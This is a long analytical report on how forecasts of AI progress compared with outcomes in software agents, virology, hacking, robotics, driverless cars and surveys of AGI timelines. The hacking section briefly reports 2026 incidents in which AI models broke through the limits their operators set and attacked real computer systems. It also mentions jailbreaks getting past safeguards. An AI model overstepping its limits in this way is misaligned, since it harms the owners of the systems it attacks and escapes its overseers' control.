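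OpenAI's figures agree better with METR's on the pace of improvement. A rise from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success. On a curve like GPT-5's, that implies a horizon 3.6 times as long, or a doubling about every 3.8 months over the seven months. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October. Both could be true if AI is quickly learning to do longer jobs some of the time but only slowly becoming reliable. Researchers may also have started giving the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

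METR tested for this difference directly in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said that the results did not surprise him. No program can tell whether a new research idea is good, so this kind of work lacks the automatic marking that helped AI at mathematics.

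*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. In 2025, however, the forecasters who were about right on benchmarks were far too low on revenue. Customers were evidently willing to pay for AI that still needed a person to check and finish its work, so Epoch's results are not necessarily a reason to trust benchmarks less and expect slower effects on the economy.

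## Virology and hacking: forecasts by security specialists

Biosecurity specialists have both underestimated and overestimated AI. One group expected it to match expert virologists on a written test at least about five years later than it did. Another expected it to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did. Before 2026, few computer security specialists made dated forecasts about AI and hacking, so there is little to check.

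### A test that AI had already passed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory research. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under thirteen suppositions about what AI could do, and said when they expected each to become true. Most of the experts' dates fell between 2030 and 2040.

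One supposition was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The median participant expected this after 2030. SecureBio and the institute then made the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025. (The institute's chart of the forecasts asks when AI would *outperform* that team, a slightly higher bar.)

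The participants had answered only months before that result, so this error differs from the ones about the Mathematical Olympiad, where the forecasters had three years of progress to predict. Here they probably erred mainly because they did not know how good existing models were, as they had no comparison with expert teams. According to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers later ran such a comparison because the experts had said that the result would matter so much. Someone who starts from an outdated idea of current AI will be years off even if they judge the pace of progress perfectly. Some of the superforecasters who overlooked Minerva's MATH score in 2022 made the same mistake.

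### How much the experts thought it mattered

The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers. Even at the minimum toll of 100,000 deaths, the extra 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches figures of the same order of magnitude from historical cases, base rates and expert opinion. It assumes that AI lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on how bad the worst cases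 are. The two studies' agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both rely on the judgement of experts who have very few real cases to learn from.

The institute's participants also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk from a different capability. They supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which raised the median expert's estimate to 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and guarded them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 1.5% estimate was for the virology test, so the 0.4% should not be compared with it.

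The 0.4% figure also depends on safeguards working. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of beginners using AI for computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Keeping models closed also does not restrict those that anyone can already download.

### What the test measures

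Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment went wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, reports that the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting images. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack.

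This test is still harder than the virology questions in an exam like MMLU, because people usually learn troubleshooting from years of failed experiments. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, even though they answered questions in their own specialties.

But each question describes a problem that somebody has already noticed. A person in a laboratory has to notice the problem, work out which details matter, and then fix it by hand, often over several days. A beginner may not know what to ask the AI or how to recognise a bad answer. A high score therefore shows that good advice is available, but not that the person receiving it can use it.

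### A trial with real laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of this. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used is not known to cause disease. The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to have internet access and leading AI models with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

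Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of success with AI runs from a quarter of the chance without it to 2.6 times that chance.

The partial results favour AI a little. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing human cells, the core task completed most often, compared with 55% of the others. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. An analysis that pools all the tasks estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. However, the researchers designed this analysis only after the main results were too sparse. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but a large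 one is hard to reconcile with the data.

One possible reason, based on the participants' chat logs, is that the models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often supplied wrong details for the most technical task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how to do something by hand. Some participants also made poor use of the models. METR notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. More practised users might have done better.

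AI helped beginners much more in tests done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score to compare. The models often did better alone than with a beginner. So beginners don't get all the help the models could give and, if the Active Site trial is a good guide, they lose most of the remaining benefit when they work in a laboratory.

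These results apply to the models of mid-2025. During 2025 OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which the AI Digest forecasters had thought unlikely. Epoch AI explains that many of the forecasters had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help, and thinks GPT-5.2 probably could. GPT-5.2 came out after the trial, so nobody in the trial tested it in the lab, and the two findings can both be right.

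### The specialists were furthest off

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts for the share of beginners who would complete the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
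| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, a study of 77 people would have four or fewer successes about once in a million tries. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would still happen only about once in 280. So all the groups overestimated the success rate, and bad luck can't explain the low result.

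The virologists' forecasts look worst mainly because they overestimated beginners. They expected 30% to succeed without AI, nearly five times the actual share, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a factor of about 1.3, close to the 1.4 in the pooled analysis, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The evidence is weak, since there were only 17 virologists and the medians may come from different people, but it suggests that virologists may be better at predicting how much AI helps than how many beginners will succeed.

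Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and gave their estimates again. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. A change of this size is sensible after a single trial of beginners, which provides little evidence about trained biologists.

The starting figure of 0.3% is odder. Experts in the earlier study had said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026, and o3 did so in April 2025. The institute's second survey began after that and defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, but its respondents still put the risk at 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, and some respondents may not have heard about o3 or may have trusted the safeguards. An expert who expected the capability after 2030 may also have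 taken "suppose it arrives by early 2026" to mean that AI would be advancing much faster in every way. When o3 passed the test, it may have seemed only that the test was easier than people had thought. The 1.5% was experts' prediction of what they would believe, which is a poor substitute for surveying them again.

The respondents also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Those figures may be too low, because AI has improved a great deal since the summer of 2025 and forecasters can overreact to a disappointing result they have just seen, much as Cotra seems to have overreacted to a surprisingly good one. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the respondents said they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%.

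### Hacking: few forecasts to check

An AI agent can attack a computer system without a person doing any physical work, so test results should reflect real ability more closely in hacking than in virology. Unfortunately, few security specialists recorded what they expected. There seem to be few if any public forecasts from before 2026 of when AI would find serious unknown flaws in widely used software, so a forecasting gap cannot be calculated.

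The nearest substitutes for forecasts by security specialists have defects. The AI Digest survey's forecast for the Cybench hacking contests was 20 points too low, but it came mostly from junior AI professionals. Metaculus' February 2025 forecast for the same question was only about 12 points too low. Forecasters there also gave an 85% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of cybersecurity risk, which it did. But according to Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, only eight people contributed to each figure.

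The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. Most doubted that AI would greatly improve non-experts' ability to cause harm (Carlini, 2025). He had not yet scored any answers, but he found that the readers' ranges were much too narrow. He had asked for ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer, but on a question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could contain it.

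AI 2027's *Security Forecast* proposes a better measure, the "hacking horizon", which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need. This resembles METR's time horizon, but it would be expensive to measure because somebody would have to pay such teams to do the tasks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), security experts estimated how AI with given scores on Cybench and another test would affect the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they did. These estimates could help a planner once the scores are known, but they don't forecast when AI will reach those scores.

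### What AI could do by 2026

The record shows what happened more clearly than what people expected. In July and August 2026, several AI models broke through the limits their operators had set and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, conclude that the incidents showed AI could hack from start to finish without human help. Specialists had known this was possible in theory, but that is not the same as predicting when it would happen.

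People with AI had gained much less in a trial that ended only months earlier. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI models such as GPT-5. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly no statistically significant benefit from AI in completing a whole attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among beginners and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

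As in the laboratory, AI helped beginners most with getting started. But the hacking trial may understate the danger more than the biology trial does. The participants given AI used models with their safeguards on, and half of them had requests refused. The trial also measured how well AI helps a person, while the incidents of that summer involved newer models acting alone. In biology someone still has to do the physical work, so a trial of assisted beginners is closer to the real threat.

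Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked security specialists what AI could already do, in a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, chose to answer this part. Of these, 92% said AI agents could find software flaws on their own, and 82% said agents matched human experts on specific tasks. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the first of the incidents on 21 July, so the answers were not a reaction to them. But nobody had asked the same people in, say, 2023 when they expected agents to be able to do this, so their answers don't show whether these abilities came early or late.

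Respondents were most worried about AI that finds flaws and turns them into attacks, which 52% called a critical risk. Several expected it to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more often, especially at small water and power companies, rather than to create wholly new kinds of attack. Respondents also expected AI to help defenders greatly, and 81% thought it would improve every defensive capability on the survey's list. Even so, 57% expected the balance to shift towards attackers. These views are compatible because both sides can use AI to find the same flaw, but a defender then has to repair every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one that is still unrepaired. The expectation about attackers is the closest these answers come to a forecast, but it had no date and no measure of the balance, so nobody will be able to score it.

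## Driverless cars, radiology and robots: forecasts that came too early

Some of the best-known forecasts about AI were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The usual modern examples are Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists and the dates companies gave for driverless cars between 2015 and 2020. People remember these forecasts because they failed, so a list of them is as selective as a list of famous underestimates and doesn't show how often optimists are wrong. The failures are still useful for studying what can hold AI back for years after it starts to look impressive.

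Robots provide better evidence, because the 2016 survey of AI researchers put physical tasks on the same fixed list as essays and poker. The published median forecast for a robot folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee was 2022. By December 2026 nobody seems to have shown a robot doing this, so the milestone is about four years late. Robots can fold clothes, but matching a shop employee's speed and care is much harder. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists folding clothes among the everyday jobs that Google DeepMind's newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, can learn.

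How far off the forecasts were depends on the survey, since researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2027. A robot that meets the standard in 2027 will be five years late by the first forecast but on time by the 2022 one.

Many specialists were still cautious about humanoid robots at the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) found plenty of scepticism even at a conference meant to build enthusiasm for them. Cosima du Pasquier, whose company works on giving robots a sense of touch, said that humanoid robots still had "a very, very big hill to climb". Robots improved a great deal within the next year.

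### Robots in late 2026

Much of the improvement came from general-purpose language models, not from systems designed for robots. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee soon had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

Astra needed no special robot training for such jobs, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), but its success varied by task. It put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Fitting the puzzle piece requires fine control of contact and force, while the block only has to land somewhere in the bowl. Astra was also slow. It usually decides where the robot's hand should go and leaves the joints to conventional software. When it had to control a four-legged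 robot's walk directly, at 50 commands a second, it could not keep up, and the robot ran for only five seconds.

The robotics company XDOF tests AI models by having them control a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 41.2% of the time, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in XDOF's test and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

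A humanoid robot is harder to control because it has to walk, look around and use two hands at once. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), several language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

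In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but AI models still fail at some simple physical tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: walking to a goal, playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes. In 90 episodes, all the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

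Playground, a firm that evaluates robot-control systems, ranks them by their odds of outscoring a rival on the same test. Its paper *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures progress by comparing the leading system with π0, the best one in October 2024. The leader's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026.

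The five-week figure depends heavily on two releases. The leader's odds rose a little over ninefold in three months, but Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised them fivefold within eight days. Two large steps so close together are weak evidence of a steady rate. The odds also measure whether a model outscores a rival, not whether it finishes a job. On the hardest tasks in a test with real robots, the top language model finishes only one in ten.

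Each success on those tasks takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, including failed attempts, or about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Playground predicts that the top model would finish about nine in ten of these tasks within a year if the recent pace held, for about $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter of them. Useful robots could be close or still some years away, depending on which trend continues.

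One reason for the long delay was a lack of data. The web supplies language models with huge amounts of text, but somebody has to operate a robot to record its movements. According to 机器之心, OpenAI once closed its robotics team because such data was too expensive. A general-purpose model avoids part of this problem by applying what it has learned elsewhere. Playground finds that models better at coding are usually also better at controlling robots.

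GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its coding scores would predict, and Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots. If so, robotics resembles automated theorem proving, which also advanced suddenly once rich laboratories took an interest. Both fields had been neglected and had progressed slowly, so people who followed them had little reason to expect a sudden advance.

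### From 96% to 99.99%

In a factory trial in the autumn of 2026, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It put them into containers in the order the line would need them. Google DeepMind, whose models controlled the robot, reported a 96% success rate. But 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that the company did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the line.

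Suppose that the 96% applies to each bracket and that the robot picks one every minute. In an eight-hour shift it would make 480 picks and about 19 mistakes, so a person would have to step in roughly every 25 minutes. At 99.99% it would make one mistake in about 21 shifts. Raising the success rate by about four percentage points would therefore cut the number of mistakes by a factor of 400.

Small error rates matter even more in long tasks. If a job has *n* steps, each with a chance *p* of success, and any mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing is *pⁿ* (assuming that mistakes are independent):

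| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds dependable, but it would fail nearly two-thirds of all 100-step jobs.

The same arithmetic applies to the time horizons of software agents. If an agent made mistakes at a constant rate and had a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task, it would be 99.99% reliable only on tasks of about 21 seconds or less. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, so this is only a rough guide. But a long time horizon doesn't mean that people can leave an AI system alone with work in which one mistake is a disaster.

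The calculation is too pessimistic for jobs in which a robot can correct its mistakes. If a robot packs 20 brackets into a container with a 96% success rate per bracket, it would fill the container correctly 44% of the time. If it noticed nine in ten of its mistakes and could retry each one once, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as breaking a plate. Mathematicians working with AI can also correct mistakes, because a proof checker finds a bad step before the system builds on it.

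Most research tests are set far below this level of reliability. Playground counts the tasks that the best robot system completes at least 80% of the time, and their share rose from 25% to 43% in three months. That is fast progress for research, but a robot that met the 80% standard could still fail with one dish in five. Progress also varies between tasks. Gemini Robotics 2.5 closes the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, while the comparison model never succeeded, according to 智东西. The Gemini model sweeps rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time.

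### Rare situations and long tests

A driverless car often can't correct a mistake by trying again. It also encounters an enormous variety of situations, most of them rare. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of dangerous situation, and a car encounters each kind once in ten million miles on average. A company could test its cars for a million miles without seeing most of these kinds, yet a car would encounter a dangerous situation about every 10,000 miles.

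A car may drive well in ordinary traffic long before it is safe without a driver. People who judge progress by ordinary traffic will expect driverless cars too soon, because most of the remaining work is on events that rarely appear in demonstrations. Simulation can provide more practice with these events, but only if someone thinks to include them.

Proving that a system is reliable also takes a long time. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A robot that succeeded in all 30 of XDOF's attempts at a task could still have a failure rate of almost one in ten. To show that it was 99.99% reliable, XDOF would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, which would take two months at its rate of 480 a day.

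Serious car accidents are much rarer than that. If human drivers had a certain kind of fatal crash once in 100 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without such a crash to show with the same confidence that they were no worse. If the company then changed the software, regulators could reasonably ask whether the earlier miles still counted.

### Liability and jobs made of many tasks

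A person who supervises an AI system can catch its mistakes and often takes the blame for those that get through. If a company removes the supervisor, it has to decide who will pay for accidents, and insurers and regulators will want evidence before they agree to the change. The cost of a single failure can therefore delay adoption even if the system performs better than a human on average.

Some of this caution is justified. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that in fields where mistakes can kill, adoption lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two-thirds of cases, so a hospital that waited for independent tests would have lost little.

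Demand for radiologists is hard to forecast for a different reason, which is that their job consists of many tasks. Besides reading scans, they advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss the results and carry out image-guided procedures. Hospitals may therefore need just as many radiologists even if AI reads scans better than people do.

Suppose reading scans takes half of a radiologist's working time and AI makes it twice as fast. That frees a quarter of the working day, so the same staff could handle a third more patients. If doctors responded to the quicker service by ordering a third more scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. Even if AI did all the reading, half of the original work would remain. A taxi driver's job has fewer parts, so when driverless taxis replace drivers depends more on safety and permission.

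Organisations also have to rearrange their work around a new tool. A hospital that gets its scans read in seconds gains little if patients still wait three weeks for a scan and another week to see a specialist. Somebody has to change the appointments, the staffing and the rules about who may sign a report. AI companies can't do most of this for their customers, and a better model does not necessarily speed it up.

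### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do.

Kapoor and colleagues reject two other positions. Some people, including many heads of AI companies, expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and compress a century of progress into a few years. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think the analysis should start from this delay and ask whether drug testing could become faster without becoming less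 safe.

They also mention that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. If they are right, engineers have made the cars safe enough, and better software alone will not end the delay because companies now have to persuade people to accept them. The essay gives no figures for the safety comparison, and any safety record covers only the roads and weather in which the cars have driven.

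Kapoor and colleagues' second argument is that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their tests, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. If this gap persists, forecasts based on benchmarks will keep predicting economic effects too early.

The argument's weakness as a forecast is that it gives no dates. Institutions can move slowly or quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues want to reform them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more specific, writing that the technologies that reshaped the world's economy, from sailing ships to container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so. On that record, a technology that came into wide use in 2023 would not reshape the economy until after 2073.

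A person can try a chatbot in a minute, whereas a factory had to reorganise its production to benefit from electric motors. The usual reply, that people have already adopted generative AI much faster than factories adopted electricity, therefore relies on an uneven comparison.

Revenue is stronger evidence, because customers don't usually keep paying for something they find useless. AI companies' revenue grew far more in 2025 than the AI Digest survey's forecasters had expected, even though those forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. Epoch AI suggests that, judging by revenue, models seem to have become useful faster than either optimists or sceptics expected. It contrasts this with the writer Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict.

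Both arguments fit the evidence if adoption depends on how much harm a mistake would do. AI has spread fastest in work that people can start without permission, where they can check the result and throw away a bad answer. Programmers can test code before they use it, and office workers can rewrite a poor draft. Rapid adoption in this kind of work doesn't show that hospitals will soon let AI treat patients unsupervised, and the long wait for driverless cars is a poor guide to how fast companies will adopt office software.

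Robots will probably follow the same pattern. A factory can fence off a robot, give it the same parts every day and pay someone to correct its mistakes, so a success rate of 96% may be enough to start. A home contains children, pets and fragile objects, and owners are unlikely to want to supervise a robot they bought to save time. Robots could therefore become common in factories years before they are reliable enough for homes.

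## Why dates for human-level AI differ by decades

In an October 2023 survey, one group of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, while another gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2116. These sound like the same event, but the dates are 69 years apart. Both groups took part in the same survey, so the difference can't come from asking different kinds of people.

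Grace and colleagues asked one group about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked the other about *full automation of labour* (FAOL), which is reached when it is possible to build machines that do any job better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

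An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Full automation of labour (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 others about FAOL, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. Earlier surveys also found a gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported that researchers in 2016 put HLMI 45 years away and FAOL 122 years away. In 2022, the dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL.

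Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL dates differ, but they suggest several possible causes. One is that only respondents asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This assumption can explain only part of the gap. A straight line between the published FAOL dates (10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116) gives about a 15% chance by 2047, when HLMI has a 50% chance. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to think it about 70% likely to stop machines that would otherwise have arrived by then.

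The FAOL group had also just estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs probably made them think of obstacles. They may have been the wrong ones, since the largest group of answers (91) put computing and mathematical jobs among the last, and AI has since advanced fastest in those fields.

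Some respondents may have read "automation" as adoption. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review for RAND, where they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. A researcher hurrying through a survey could misread the question just as these specialists did.

Respondents to the same survey expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in 27 years, but expected HLMI in only 24. Together, the answers oddly imply that machines would be better than people at everything about three years before they could solve such a problem.

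### How three answers become a date

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. Its cumulative probability rises from zero towards 100% along a curve with two parameters, one that sets its shape and one that stretches it in time. In the simplest case, the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), where *θ* is the average wait.

Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within ten years, 19% within twenty and 41% within fifty. These answers fit the simple curve almost exactly, with *θ* at about 95 years, and the curve reaches 50% after 66 years. The respondent never gave that date. It results from the organisers' choice of curve, and another curve through the same points could reach 50% decades earlier or later. The FAOL date of 2116 was 93 years away, but the fixed-year questions usually went no further than fifty years.

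A gamma curve also cannot represent a chance that the event never happens. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every job still gets a curve that approaches 100%.

The average FAOL curve is flatter than the average HLMI curve, so the same change in confidence moves its date further. The HLMI curve climbs from 10% to 50% in 20 years, or two percentage points a year, while the FAOL curve takes 79 years, or about half a point a year. If everyone became ten points more confident, the HLMI date would move about five years earlier and the FAOL date about twenty. This helps explain why the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 and the HLMI date only 13. The larger move doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds more about jobs than about tasks.

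Forecasts also depend on whether a survey gives experts fixed years and asks for probabilities, or gives them fixed probabilities and asks for years. The estimated wait for HLMI was 17 years with one version and 34 with the other. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. Even 34 years is less than the combined estimate of 37 from 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates is more trustworthy than any particular date.

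Wording can have much larger effects than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but wording probably affects their answers too.

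### What LEAP asked

LEAP avoids some of these problems. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. The organisers survey them roughly once a month and ask for reasons as well as numbers. For most quantities, each person gives a middle estimate and a range, so the organisers don't have to guess the shape of anyone's uncertainty from a few points. They also survey superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

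In spring 2026 they asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even this definition is not quite stable, since a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes AGI as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher standard.

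The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050. Together, these give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation with the experts' quartile dates gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures reaches 50% in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

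Strictly, medians can't be multiplied in this way, because the expert with the middle probability may not be the one with the middle date. For example, three experts might give AGI before 2100 chances of 95%, 80% and 40%, and, if it does happen, give chances of 50%, 90% and 20%, respectively, that it will have come by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the experts' own overall chances are about 48%, 72% and 8%, with a median of 48%. If the first and third experts swapped their second answers, both medians would stay the same, but the overall chances would become 19%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Only the individual answers could show how far off the 40% is for LEAP, so it is a rough estimate.

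LEAP's date is surprisingly late, three years after the date that the 2023 respondents gave for HLMI. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, allows AI to cost more than people and lets it fail at a tenth of the tasks, whereas HLMI's definition makes none of these exceptions. The LEAP experts also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. The methods differ, and LEAP's standard is higher in one respect, since it compares AI with very good professionals. But the LEAP experts probably still expect slower progress than the 2023 respondents did.

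### The question that LEAP had to correct

For LEAP's AGI question, panellists estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. An earlier question that also relied on the panel's judgement caused trouble. In 2025 the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

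Critics pointed out that the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is then 21.5%, more than twice the chance she gives the scenario itself. At least one superforecaster on the panel said that he had misunderstood the question, and others probably had too.

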